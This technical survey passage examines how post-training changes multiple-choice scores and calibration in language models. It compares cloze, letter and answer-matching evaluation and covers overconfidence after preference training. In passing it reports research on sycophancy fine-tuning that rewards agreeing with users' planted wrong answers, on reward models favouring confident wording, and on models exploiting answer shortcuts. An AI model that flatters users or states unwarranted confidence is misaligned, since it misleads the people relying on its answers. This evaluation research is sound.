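With r = 0.60 and b = 0.75, the model scores 58.8%. If training raises b to 0.90 and leaves r unchanged, the score rises to 65.5%. If training instead raises b to 0.90 but lowers r to 0.50, the score stays at 58.8%. A developer would see no change, although the model recognises the right option on a sixth fewer questions. Cloze scoring doesn't involve letters, so better binding could not offset the loss there.

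Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, found large differences of this kind among 56 base models. By training on the test task, they mean practice with the type of task in a benchmark, as opposed to training on the benchmark's own questions. Around late 2023, developers' reports began to mention practices that could amount to this, such as adding instruction data to initial training. The team therefore split the models at November 2023 and fitted their accuracy as:

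accuracy = α × max(0, log C − c) + θN + chance

C is the amount of computation in initial training, c is the point at which accuracy starts to rise above chance, and N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones. θ is then the average advantage of newer models over older ones with the same amount of computation. The table gives its size in points:

| Benchmark | Cloze scoring | Letter scoring | Letter scoring after the same extra training |
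|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.8 | about 7 | 0.5 |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.1 | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag | 1.2 | 11.4 | 0.9 |

Only the gaps in the middle column of scores are statistically significant. On the same questions, the newer models did much better than older ones when they had to pick a letter, but about equally well when they did not. Leaked test questions are an unlikely explanation, because memorised answers should have raised the cloze scores too. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues conclude that newer models lead on MMLU largely because they are better at multiple-choice questions, not necessarily because they know more.

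The last column shows the results of their remedy, which was to fine-tune every model on the same set of about 100,000 multiple-choice questions, taken from the training sets of other benchmarks, before testing it. The older models often gained more than ten points. The newer ones gained little, presumably because they had already had enough practice.

Another experiment resembles a comparison of models before and after post-training. The team fine-tuned copies of the older models on the practice questions, and the copies scored 8.6 points higher on MMLU than the originals. When the team then trained both the originals and the copies further on the same questions, the difference shrank to 0.6 points. For 36 instruction-tuned and chat models, the same further training reduced the gap between newer and older models from 6.3 points to 0.1.

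An evaluator could check a retention claim with this remedy by giving the base model and the post-trained model the same practice questions, then comparing their scores. The practice questions have to match the test fairly closely. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used practice questions that mostly had four options, so the models seldom practised answering with letters after D. On MMLU-Pro, which has up to ten options per question, practice narrowed the gap only from 3.6 points to 2.4, and the gap remained significant. When the researchers cut the test to four options, practice narrowed the gap from 4.9 points to 1.6, which was no longer significant.

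The extra training can also change what the evaluator is trying to measure. Five of the more recent models or model families got worse at the standard learning rate, so the team had to use a lower one. The training might also restore knowledge that post-training had made harder to access. Equal scores afterwards would therefore show that both checkpoints can reach the same level with extra training, but not that post-training left the model's knowledge unchanged.

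Some tasks have no suitable training questions, so the remedy of fine-tuning on them is unavailable. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) uses reinforcement learning at test time instead. Like fine-tuning, this made model rankings on two math benchmarks, GSM8K and MathQA, much more alike. Agreement between rankings is only indirect evidence about comparisons between two checkpoints of one model.

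### Ranking statements instead of options

The cloze score is not necessarily a measure of knowledge, even if it stays the same while letter scores rise. In *Likelihood Ranking doesn't Scale Like Prompting in LLMs*, Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026) removed the question as well as the list of options. They tested 95 open-weight models, with about 0.1 billion to 104 billion parameters, on 88,910 questions from ten datasets, including MMLU-Pro, ARC, OpenBookQA and TruthfulQA.

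They used another model, gpt-oss-20b, to turn each question into one affirmative statement per option, keeping as much of the original wording as possible. A question about what type of water formation clouds form would become "The type of water formation formed by clouds is", followed by each option in turn. They discarded questions for which gpt-oss-20b wrote too many or too few statements. They then gave each statement to the tested model on its own, with no instructions, and computed its perplexity:

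perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log P(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁))

N is the number of tokens in the whole statement. Lower perplexity means more predictable text, and the statement with the lowest perplexity counted as the model's answer.

For comparison, they showed each model the question with its lettered options, told it to reply with only the letter, and extracted the answer from up to 15 generated tokens. Instruction-tuned models got a direct question, in their chat template if they had one, and base models got a sentence to complete.

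Accuracy from ranking statements improved only slowly with model size and levelled off well below the best prompted results, with nearly the same curve for base and instruction-tuned models. Prompted accuracy rose steeply with size. Small models often did worse with prompting than with ranking, while large models did far better. Prompting overtook ranking at a smaller size in instruction-tuned models than in base models. The pattern was similar on each dataset, although the crossover size varied.

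In an early experiment on 51 of the models, Bondielli and colleagues listed the question and options in the prompt and scored the full text of each option by its perplexity. These scores rose with model size about as steeply as prompted accuracy. The models therefore seem to benefit from seeing the alternatives, whether or not they have to write an answer.

This control has limits. The difference between the two slopes was not significant (p = 0.58), but that doesn't prove the slopes are equal. The correlation between the two accuracies across models was 0.54, so one only moderately predicts the other. The experiment scored the text of the options rather than their letters, so it supports the same conclusion about letter scoring only by analogy.

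Bondielli and colleagues interpret the results to mean that instruction tuning mainly improves how a model turns its preferences into answers, and changes the preferences it acquired in initial training much less. Part of the gain under prompting may simply come from the scoring, since their software marked a reply as wrong if it repeated several options, which a base model is more likely to do.

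The main objection is that the likelihood of a statement is a poor measure of knowledge. Rare wording can lower the score of a true statement, as it can lower the score of an option in cloze scoring. Perplexity also favors long options when the rest of the statement is hard to predict. Suppose the statements about soup all begin "To keep soup hot for several hours, a cook should pour it into", and these 14 tokens have an average log-probability of −2.5. Earlier, the four-token "a vacuum flask" scored slightly higher than the seven-token "a saucepan with the lid taken off", at −1.38 per token against −1.41. Averaged over the whole statement, the flask gets −2.25 and the saucepan −2.14. The saucepan now scores higher because it adds more tokens that are easier to predict than the opening.

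Two language models checked a sample of 900 statements and judged that 99% kept the meaning of the original question and option. One of them also found that the statements for a question shared a template in 95% of cases. The median statement was about one token shorter than its source. However, the options for one question can still differ in length, so the problem with the saucepan remains. For most of the models tested, the average difference in perplexity between the best and second-best statement was close to zero, so a small bias could often change the result.

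The weak effect of model size is a reason to doubt statement ranking as a measure of knowledge. A model with 70 billion parameters has far more knowledge than one with 135 million, but it scores only modestly higher. Statement ranking would be even less likely to detect the smaller changes that post-training might cause. Ordinary cloze scoring does better. In the comparison by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, cloze scores improved more smoothly and predictably with computation than letter scores did.

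Bondielli and colleagues accept much of this objection. They say statement ranking is still sensitive to wording, and suggest correcting for how probable each option is in general, as PMI does. Their comparative finding still holds, because the trends differed greatly even though the models and questions were the same. But the flat curve for statement ranking is weak evidence that instruction tuning leaves knowledge unchanged.

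### When cloze and letter scores disagree about a change

The most useful comparison for a retention claim is between the changes that cloze and letter scoring measure on the same questions. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) makes this comparison for quantization, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits to save memory. Quantization isn't post-training, but both raise the question of whether a changed model has kept its abilities.

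They tested eight instruction-tuned models with up to 1.7 billion parameters before and after quantization to 8 and 4 bits. One model, SmolLM2-1.7B, shows how much the scoring rule can matter. The test was HaluEval, in which a model chooses between a correct and an invented answer:

| Scoring rule | Change in accuracy at 4 bits, in points |
|---|---|
| Cloze, averaged per token | +9.8 |
| Cloze, summed | +0.8 |
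| Letters, original order | −13.6 |
| Letters, average of both orders | −7.3 |

All of these changes except +0.8 are statistically significant. Depending on the rule, one could truthfully report that quantization improved the model, damaged it or made no clear difference.

Across 64 such changes, the correlation between cloze and letter scoring was 0.10. Random error alone would keep it below 1, so Abbas and colleagues estimated the highest correlation they could expect. They repeatedly split the questions into random halves and correlated the changes measured on each half. This gave a reliability of 0.70 for cloze scoring and 0.84 for letter scoring, for a maximum expected correlation of √(0.70 × 0.84), or about 0.77. The observed correlation is far lower, so the two methods must be measuring largely different things.

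Letter scores can reflect a model's preference for certain positions in the list. HaluEval's original order always puts the correct answer first. SmolLM2-135M scored 97.5% with letters in that order and 0.5% when the team reversed it, while its cloze score was 47.6%. Quantization to 4 bits significantly changed how often each of the eight models chose the first option, by up to 11.0 points. But when the team averaged letter scores over every rotation of the options, their correlation with cloze scores was still only 0.13, so position preference can't fully explain why the two methods disagree.

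Abbas and colleagues recommend cloze scoring with more than one normalisation for small models. One normalisation is not enough because, in their results, only one of ten changes that were significant with the per-token average remained significant in the same direction under both the plain sum and PMI.

These very small models are probably a worst case. Even before quantization, they chose the same answer only 45% of the time when the options were reversed, so they were poor at binding letters to answers. For the larger chat models that Lyu and colleagues studied, the change measured by letter scoring was usually within four points of the change in written answers. The two measurements may differ more when a base model has trouble with letters and its post-trained version does not.

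### Answering without the question

A model can also choose the right option without using the question. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen3-4B to pick the correct answer from the options alone. They trained it on each benchmark's training set, or on half of the test questions if there was no training set, and measured accuracy on held-out questions. The last column below shows the model's improvement over guessing as a share of the gap between guessing and a perfect score.

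| Benchmark | Guessing | Options only | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 25% | 39% | 19% |
| SuperGPQA (graduate-level subjects) | 10% | 34% | 27% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% | 34% |
| TruthfulQA, second version | 50% | 83% | 66% |
| HellaSwag | 25% | 87% | 83% |

A model can beat chance from the options alone only if the right answers differ from the wrong ones in ways it can learn. In the first version of TruthfulQA, for example, picking the odd one out worked well. Wrong options written by a language model may add to these differences. MMLU-Pro used GPT-4 Turbo to expand MMLU's four options to ten, which should have made guessing harder, but accuracy from the options alone rose slightly.

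Without fine-tuning, Qwen3-4B scored 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone, so the fine-tuning added 18 points without showing the model any questions. This shows that post-training could teach models to use such cues, though it doesn't prove that they rely on them when they can see the question. A model could also learn the cues from a benchmark's own training set. Giving both checkpoints the same practice, the proposed remedy, could teach them too if the practice questions share the test's patterns.

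Shortcuts also make a benchmark less sensitive to capability losses. A model that had fully learned HellaSwag's patterns could lose all understanding of the passages and still score 87%. MMLU is much less vulnerable to shortcuts, but a model could still score in the high thirties without retaining any of the knowledge the questions test.

### Answer matching

Chandak and colleagues propose a method that removes the options. The tested model sees only the question and writes an answer. A second model, the matcher, then gets the question, the written answer and the correct option, and judges whether the two answers mean the same thing. The matcher doesn't need to be able to solve the problem, because it has the correct answer.

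To test the method, they compared several kinds of grading with a reliable standard, question by question. They measured agreement with Scott's π:

π = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. For the hardest problems in MATH, software can check written answers by fixed rules, and this served as the standard for Qwen2.5-7B's answers:

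| Grading method | Scott's π |
|---|---|
| Answer matching by DeepSeek-V3 | 0.98 |
| Answer matching by Qwen3-1.7B | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek-V3 judging without the correct answer | 0.72 |
| Tested model judges each option separately as true or false | 0.43 |
| Multiple choice | 0.26 |
| Cloze scoring | 0.07 |

In 85% of the disagreements between multiple choice and the standard, the model chose the right answer from the list but got the problem wrong when it wrote its own answer. Judging the options separately gave about the same average accuracy as answer matching (roughly 50% and 52%) but often marked different problems correct.

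The earlier advice to prefer cloze scoring does not extend to hard math problems, where the cloze score was almost unrelated to whether the model could solve a problem. These problems need several steps of working, and cloze scoring gives the model no room for them. This result is weak evidence about simple factual questions, which a model can often answer at once.

Factual questions have no fixed rules for checking an answer, so Chandak and colleagues graded written answers by hand. They kept questions that two graders considered specific enough to have one correct answer: 493 from MMLU-Pro and 126 from GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. On both sets, recent matchers, which are models that compare a written answer with the correct one, agreed with a human grader about as well as the two graders agreed with each other, and even Qwen3-4B came close. Multiple-choice results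 and models that judged answers without seeing the correct one agreed much less with the human grades.

Removing the options from the GPQA-Diamond questions lowered accuracy by more than 20% and also changed the models' ranking. Some commercial chat models moved up, while a few open-weight models with strong multiple-choice scores dropped sharply. These shifts show that skill at choosing among options and skill at answering without them can vary separately.

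Answer matching cost about the same as having models write out their multiple-choice answers, or less, because models wrote longer replies when they saw the options. They often solved the problem first and then went through the list. Answer matching is still much more expensive than letter scoring.

Many existing questions can't be used without their options, because they make sense only with them or have several correct answers. Filtering these out removed more than half of the questions and left a larger share from science and mathematics, so an unchanged score on the rest would be weaker evidence that ability in law or history was unchanged. Chandak and colleagues also did not test whether the matcher would wrongly accept a vague answer or several answers at once. If post-training taught a model to hedge like this, its score might rise without any gain in knowledge.

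Base models may not answer an open question at all. A matcher would mark those replies wrong, so evaluators would have to get the base model to answer before they could treat a difference in scores as a change in knowledge.

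## Calibration before and after post-training

Multiple-choice accuracy measures how often a model's top option is right, not how much probability the model gave it. Post-training often changes that probability substantially.

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence should be correct. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) points out that calibration is separate from accuracy. A model that reports 70% confidence for every answer and gets 70% of them right is perfectly calibrated, even though its confidence doesn't help identify which answers are wrong.

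Most studies read confidence from one of three places:

- Option probabilities are the shares of probability that the model gives to the listed options, usually the letters A to D, rescaled to add up to 1.
- Sampled-answer frequencies come from asking the same question many times. If 35 of 50 replies give the same answer, the model's confidence in it is 70%.
- Stated confidence is what the model writes about its own answer, such as "90%" or "fairly sure".

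Likelihood scoring uses only the option probabilities, so evidence about the other two bears on it indirectly at best.

### Expected calibration error

To measure calibration, evaluators sort answers into bins by confidence. In each bin, they compare the average confidence with the share of answers that are right. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

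ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / N) × |share rightₘ − average confidenceₘ|

In this invented case, a base model answers 100 four-option questions. On 40 of them, it gives the options probabilities of 0.50, 0.30, 0.10 and 0.10. On another 40, the probabilities are 0.75, 0.15, 0.05 and 0.05, and on the last 20 they are 0.95, 0.03, 0.01 and 0.01. Further training then sharpens the probabilities, in effect squaring each one and rescaling each question's four to add up to 1.

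| Questions | Right | Share right | Confidence before | Gap before | Confidence after | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 22 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.694 | 0.144 |
| 40 | 30 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.953 | 0.203 |
| 20 | 18 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.999 | 0.099 |

Before training, the ECE is 0.4 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.03. Afterwards it is 0.4 × 0.144 + 0.4 × 0.203 + 0.2 × 0.099 = 0.159. The model chooses the same 100 answers both times, and 70 of them are right.

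Studies compute ECE in different ways. Some use bins of equal width and others put the same number of answers in each bin. Some count only the chosen option and others count all four. Suppose a model always gives its top option a probability of 1 and is right 60% of the time. Its ECE is 0.40 if only the chosen option counts. If all four count, its ECE is 0.20, because a quarter of the predictions have a gap of 0.40 and the other three quarters, which all have a probability of 0, have a gap of 0.133.

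A low ECE can also be uninformative, as with the model whose confidence is always 70%. The Brier score, the mean squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), reveals this better. That model has an ECE of zero and a Brier score of 0.210. The base model in the table has a higher ECE but a better (lower) Brier score, 0.194, because its confidence partly separates right answers from wrong ones. Sharpening worsens its Brier score to 0.219.

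AUC measures only this separation, since it compares the confidence of right answers with that of wrong ones. In the table, AUC is 0.67 before and after sharpening because the three groups of questions stay in the same order.

### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling is the standard repair for overconfidence. It divides every logit by a number T, the temperature, before the softmax. This has the same effect as raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling:

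new P(i) = P(i)^(1/T) / Σⱼ P(j)^(1/T)

A temperature T above 1 flattens the distribution, and one below 1 sharpens it. Evaluators choose the T that gives the lowest calibration error on one set of questions, then apply it to other questions. Squaring the probabilities corresponds to T = 0.5, so T = 2 would exactly undo the sharpening in the table. If a model gives four options probabilities of 0.99, 0.007, 0.002 and 0.001, applying T = 2.5 lowers the first to 0.78.

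Changing the temperature doesn't change which of the four letters has the highest probability. If training only sharpens or flattens the distribution over letters, letter accuracy therefore can't change, even if calibration gets much worse.

Changing the temperature leaves every answer the same, but it can change how questions rank by confidence. Suppose a model's probabilities are 0.50, 0.48, 0.01 and 0.01 on one question, and 0.45, 0.19, 0.18 and 0.18 on another. Halving the temperature squares these probabilities and rescales them to sum to 1. The model's top confidence becomes 0.52 on the first question and 0.67 on the second, so the second now ranks higher. AUC depends on this ranking, so it can move a little when the temperature changes.

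### When sharpening changes accuracy

Cloze scoring multiplies probabilities from several positions, and sharpening rescales each position separately. That can reorder the options. Suppose options A and B have two tokens each:

| | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| First token | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Second token | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Whole option | 0.25 | **0.27** |
| First token after sharpening | 0.658 | 0.237 |
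| Second token after sharpening | 0.658 | 0.988 |
| Whole option after sharpening | **0.433** | 0.234 |

At the first position, a third token has the remaining 0.2. The squares of the three probabilities are 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04, which add up to 0.38, so A's first token rises to 0.25 / 0.38 = 0.658 and B's falls to 0.09 / 0.38 = 0.237. After A's first token, the alternatives to its second token have 0.3 and 0.2, so A's second token also rises to 0.25 / 0.38 = 0.658. After B's first token, the only alternative to its second token has 0.1, so B's second token rises to 0.81 / 0.82 = 0.988.

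Squaring the two products without rescaling would have kept B ahead, 0.073 to 0.063. The order reverses because the probability of A's second token could rise much further than that of B's, which was already close to 1. Dividing by length doesn't undo the reversal, since both options have two tokens. If B is the right answer, cloze scoring now marks the model wrong, even though the model ranks the tokens at every position as it did before.

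For written answers, the effect of sharpening depends on how the software picks tokens. Sharpening changes nothing if the software always takes the most probable token, but if it draws tokens at random, the model gives its most probable answer more often. For example, a model that assigns 0.6 to the right letter and 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 to the others is right in 60% of samples. Squaring these probabilities and rescaling them to sum to 1 raises that to 86%. If the right letter is the one with 0.2, the rate drops from 20% to under 10%. A model whose most probable answer is usually right therefore gains accuracy on random samples without learning anything about the questions.

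| Measure | What it uses | Effect of sharpening |
|---|---|---|
| Letter accuracy | The top letter | None |
| Cloze accuracy | Products over several positions | Can reorder the options |
| Accuracy of written answers, most probable token | The top token at each position | None |
| Accuracy of written answers, random sampling | The whole distribution | Moves towards the accuracy of the favorite answer |
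| AUC | The order of confidence across questions | Usually small |
| ECE, Brier score, perplexity, average probability of the right option | The probabilities themselves | Changes directly |

Some retention tests use measures from the last row. One scoring rule for TruthfulQA, for example, adds up the probability shares of the true answers. Such a score may change only because the model's confidence changed.

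### Option probabilities after post-training

The best-known evidence is from 2023, when OpenAI plotted the probabilities GPT-4 gave to answer letters on some MMLU questions against the share of those answers that were correct. The base model's points lay close to the line of perfect calibration, while the post-trained model's lay far from it. GPT-4's average exam score stayed stable after post-training, but those exams were separate tests, so the average doesn't show whether accuracy also stayed stable on these MMLU questions.

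Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) found in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* that Anthropic's base models, with up to 52 billion parameters, were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions with lettered options. Replacing the last option with "none of the above" hurt both accuracy and calibration, because even the largest model avoided that option.

Kadavath and colleagues ran a quick experiment on a model trained with human preferences. The model looked badly miscalibrated, but the same temperature of 2.5 largely fixed this on three evaluations. This suggests that training mostly changed the scale of the probabilities and left their order intact. They warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that adjusting the temperature can't fix.

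Later results suggest that some training does. Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, tested four post-trained models on 2,000 questions from MMLU and two other benchmarks. Three of the models had gone through direct preference optimization (DPO), a form of preference training that needs no reward model. The team compared temperature scaling with fine-tuning on 3,000 questions from the same benchmarks:

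| Model | ECE | ECE after temperature scaling | ECE after fine-tuning | Accuracy | Accuracy after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B | 0.195 | 0.113 | 0.024 | 62.3% | 64.1% |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.142 | 0.060 | 0.038 | 43.4% | 44.8% |
| OLMo 2-7B | 0.156 | 0.067 | 0.054 | 62.1% | 66.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.201 | 0.080 | 0.065 | 63.3% | 65.1% |

Temperature scaling removed between 42% and 60% of the calibration error. More error remained on the Tulu model than sharpening alone would leave, if its base model was as well calibrated as base models usually are. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024) had already proposed predicting a separate temperature for each token in *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling*, because the shift in calibration after preference training varies.

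Xiao and colleagues attribute the overconfidence to preference collapse. If 70% of people prefer one reply to another, a model that reflected their preferences would favor that reply by 70 to 30. Preference training tends to push the ratio well beyond this, towards 100 to 0. Xiao and colleagues argue that this effect carries over to lettered options, where the model puts nearly all its probability on one letter whether or not it is right.

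The explanation fits the pattern, but the sample can't show how common the problem is, because the team chose these four models for their poor calibration and left out Meta's official Llama-3.1-8B because it was decently calibrated.

Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, give a cleaner comparison. They measured letter probabilities on MMLU for six pairs of base and instruction-tuned models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families. They also ran the instruction-tuned models with the base models' plain-text prompt, which separates the effect of training from that of the chat template. These are the averages over the six pairs:

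| Model and prompt | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, plain text | 68.1% | 0.062 | 0.153 |
| Instruction-tuned, plain text | 71.8% | 0.193 | 0.217 |
| Instruction-tuned, chat template | 72.9% | 0.220 | 0.232 |

Most of the loss in calibration appears even without the chat template. Qwen3-30B is the clearest example of why this matters for claims that a model retained its capabilities. With the same plain-text prompt before and after post-training, its accuracy went from 81.4% to 82.1%, which a model report would describe as unchanged, but its expected calibration error (ECE) almost tripled, from 0.040 to 0.113.

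Fifteen of the 18 reported accuracies are whole multiples of 1/285, so the sample was probably only 285 questions, and Qwen3-30B's gain would then be two questions. The paper also describes an ECE that counts all four options, but the reported values don't fit that. Gemma 3 4B was right 58.1% of the time with its chat template and had an ECE of 0.421. At that accuracy, complete confidence in every answer would give an ECE of about 0.42 if only the chosen options counted, and 0.21 if all four did. Neither issue changes the main result, which holds for all six pairs.

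*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) tracks probabilities through successive stages of post-training, including the public checkpoints of Tülu 3, a version of Llama-3.1-8B. It reports that first-token probabilities sharpened at every stage, from supervised fine-tuning through DPO to reinforcement learning on checkable answers. The number of confident errors grew by up to 13.7 times. Sharpening can produce much of that growth without any loss of knowledge. In the invented table, the number of wrong answers with confidence above 0.9 rises from 2 to 12, although no answer changes.

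Not all training has a clear effect. For Sahoo (2026), in *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, the question was whether rewarding a model for agreeing with users would ruin its calibration. Sahoo trained Qwen3-8B by reinforcement learning with a reward of +1 for agreeing with a planted wrong answer, −1 for contradicting it and +0.2 for hedging, plus a bonus for confident wording. A control model received ordinary fine-tuning on correct trivia answers. All three versions then answered 1,000 MMLU questions by letter scoring:

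| Model | ECE | 95% interval | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.097 | 0.075 to 0.126 | 55.6% |
| Fine-tuned on correct answers | 0.099 | 0.081 to 0.130 | 53.9% |
| Rewarded for agreeing | 0.103 | 0.082 to 0.135 | 54.9% |

The increase of 0.006 was not significant (p = 0.38), so despite the title the experiment found no collapse. The intervals are several times wider than the difference, so it doesn't rule one out. Training ran for only 750 steps, and the model was resistant to it. In two of three sample prompts before training, the model corrected the planted error. The paper describes the starting checkpoint as having raw pretrained weights but also attributes its resistance to instruction tuning, so it is unclear whether this was a base model. The bonus also rewarded confident wording, which is closer to stated confidence than to the letter probabilities Sahoo measured.

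Sahoo's repair method, matrix scaling, multiplies the log-probabilities of the four answer letters by a fitted matrix and adds a fitted constant to each. Unlike temperature scaling, it can change which letter ranks first, for example by lowering A on every question if the model chooses A too often. After fitting on 200 questions, it raised accuracy on 800 others by between 1.5 and 3.0 points. A calibration correction can therefore change a benchmark score, so evaluators who apply one have to say which kind they used.

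### Sampled answers and the training objective

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, asked why base models should be calibrated at all and which kinds of training should break that calibration. To measure a model's confidence, they sampled 50 replies to each question, grouped those that gave the same answer in different words, and took the largest group's share of the replies.

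Their explanation starts from the loss that initial training minimises, which is the negative log-probability of the correct text. Take a set of questions with two possible answers, where the model's favorite is right 60% of the time. Let c be the probability the model gives to its favorite:

average loss = −0.6 × ln(c) − 0.4 × ln(1 − c)

The loss is 0.696 at confidence c = 0.7 and reaches its minimum, 0.673, at c = 0.6. A model that is 70% confident could therefore reduce its loss by lowering its confidence to 60%, and long training should make such easy improvements. Supervised fine-tuning uses the same loss, so it should preserve calibration on data similar to its training data.

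A reward for correct answers has a different optimum. If the model gives its favorite answer with probability c, its expected reward is:

average reward = 0.6 × c + 0.4 × (1 − c)

The expected reward is 0.52 at c = 0.6 and rises to its maximum of 0.60 at c = 1, where the model always gives its most likely answer even though that answer is wrong 40% of the time.

The argument holds only if the model can estimate, before it writes the first word, how likely it is to end up answering "Paris", because it needs that estimate to adjust its confidence. That is plausible for a short factual answer and much less so for a long calculation. Nakkiran and colleagues proved the link between calibration and the loss, but they support the remaining steps with weaker theorems and experiments.

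One study ran more than 650 evaluations on models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, using two sets of math problems and two of factual questions. Base models that answered directly were nearly always well calibrated, whether they answered in one word or a full sentence. Many instruction-tuned models were overconfident. In one family built on Mistral-7B, the base model and the version with supervised fine-tuning were both better calibrated than the version that had also gone through DPO. This comparison separates the training stages, but it covers only one model family.

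Even base models were miscalibrated on math when they reasoned before answering, but in the opposite direction, toward underconfidence. On grade-school problems, their most common answer was almost always right but appeared in far fewer than 100% of the samples. The way an evaluator prompts a model can therefore make it look miscalibrated, so comparing a base model that answers directly with a post-trained model that reasons first would mix the effects of prompting and post-training.

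### Reinforcement learning on checkable answers

A reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else favors guessing over expressing uncertainty. A guess with a 30% chance of being right receives 0.3 on average, while "I don't know" receives 0. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) describes this incentive and notes that training with this reward can put most of a model's probability on a single output.

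In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on Qwen3-8B, which had already been post-trained. They calculated confidence from the token probabilities of the model's written reply, not from option probabilities or sampled frequencies. During training, average confidence on the AIME 2024 competition problems rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98.

The paper concludes that the training worsens calibration, but the results in its main table are less clear. Averaged over five math benchmarks, accuracy rose from 49.0% to 60.4%, confidence rose by less, and ECE fell from 0.311 to 0.248. ECE fell on all five benchmarks.

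The paper's case for growing overconfidence relies on a second measure, which adds up only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy and rose from 0.312 to 0.362. By the paper's formula, this sum is part of ECE and can't exceed it, yet 0.362 is well above the reported ECE of 0.248. The AIME figures are also inconsistent. A model with an average confidence of 0.88 and an accuracy of 27.5% must have an ECE of at least 0.60, but the table gives 0.461. The rise in confidence is believable because it agrees with the sharpening reported in other work, but we can't tell from these numbers whether calibration got worse.

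Ma and colleagues also claim to prove that the reward forces the model to put all its probability on one reply. But any distribution over correct replies earns the full reward, so training can concentrate probability on one correct reply but doesn't have to.

Developers can instead reward calibration directly. One method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), asks the model to write its confidence q after the answer and subtracts a penalty for being far off:

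reward = correct − (q − correct)²

Here "correct" is 1 or 0. The expected reward is highest when the stated confidence q equals the probability p that the answer is right. In tests on Qwen3-8B, training with this reward gave stated confidence an ECE of 0.139, compared with 0.372 after ordinary training. Accuracy was 56.5%, slightly below the 57.4% of the ordinarily trained model when it also had to state its confidence. Ma and colleagues' own method applies the correctness reward only to the solution tokens and the calibration reward only to the confidence-statement tokens. It reached an ECE of 0.128 and an accuracy of 60.8%. This kind of training therefore does not have to produce poor calibration, at least for stated confidence.

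### Stated confidence

Reward models trained on human preferences seem to push stated confidence upwards. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) added a high confidence score (7 to 10) to one copy of a reply and a low one (0 to 3) to another. The reward models they tested consistently gave a higher reward to the high-confidence copy, even when people had rejected the reply. Models trained with such rewards then stated mostly high confidence on a set of commonsense questions, whereas before preference training they had used more of the scale.

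Wording shows a similar bias. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), one open reward model gave average scores of 4.03 to answers phrased as plain statements, 0.82 to answers with an expression of certainty, and −1.86 to answers with an expression of doubt. Models still preferred certainty to doubt at the maximum sampling temperature. Flattening the token probabilities can correct a model's option probabilities without making its wording less confident.

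Base models show the same gap between the two measures. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense also asked their models to rate each of the four MMLU options separately as a percentage. The base version of Llama-3.1-8B had an ECE of 0.066 on its letter probabilities but 0.348 on these percentages. Instruction tuning and the chat template raised the ECE on the percentages to 0.513. Gemma 3 4B's was 0.713. A model that rated every option 100% would have an ECE of 0.75, since only one option in four is right.

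Part of the overconfidence depends on who appears to have given the answer. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues placed the same answer in either the model's turn or the user's, then measured the model's confidence that it was right. Average confidence was higher when the answer was in the model's turn, by 18 points when stated as a percentage, 27 points on a verbal scale from "very low" to "very high", and 16 points when measured as the probability of the token "True". The question, answer and weights were the same in both cases, so the gap can't reflect a difference in knowledge.

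### Whether lost calibration is a lost capability

If capability means knowledge in the weights, a loss of calibration that a single temperature can correct is not a loss of capability. The probabilities still rank the options in the same order, and anyone with access to them can restore the scale. The finding stated in the title of *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness* (2024) is consistent with this.

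Sharpening can increase undetected errors in use without changing the benchmark score. Suppose a company's software accepts any answer with a confidence above 0.9 and sends the rest to a person. With the base model from the invented table, the software accepts 20 answers, 2 of them wrong. After the sharpening, it accepts 60, 12 of them wrong. The benchmark score is 70% both times, but the company has six times as many undetected errors. If someone notices the change, raising the threshold to 0.99 would restore the old result exactly. Most users can't make that correction because they see only the text and have to rely on stated confidence.

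A fall in AUC is more serious than a rise in ECE because it means that confidence has become worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, and adjusting a single temperature may not fix this. In Ma and colleagues' experiment, the AUC of token-based confidence fell from 0.796 to 0.749, and that of stated confidence fell from 0.609 to 0.532, which is close to chance. Some of this decline may come from the gain in accuracy, since the trained model's remaining errors are different and perhaps harder to detect. Comparing AUC only on questions where both checkpoints give the same answer would remove this problem, because both would then have the same right and wrong answers.

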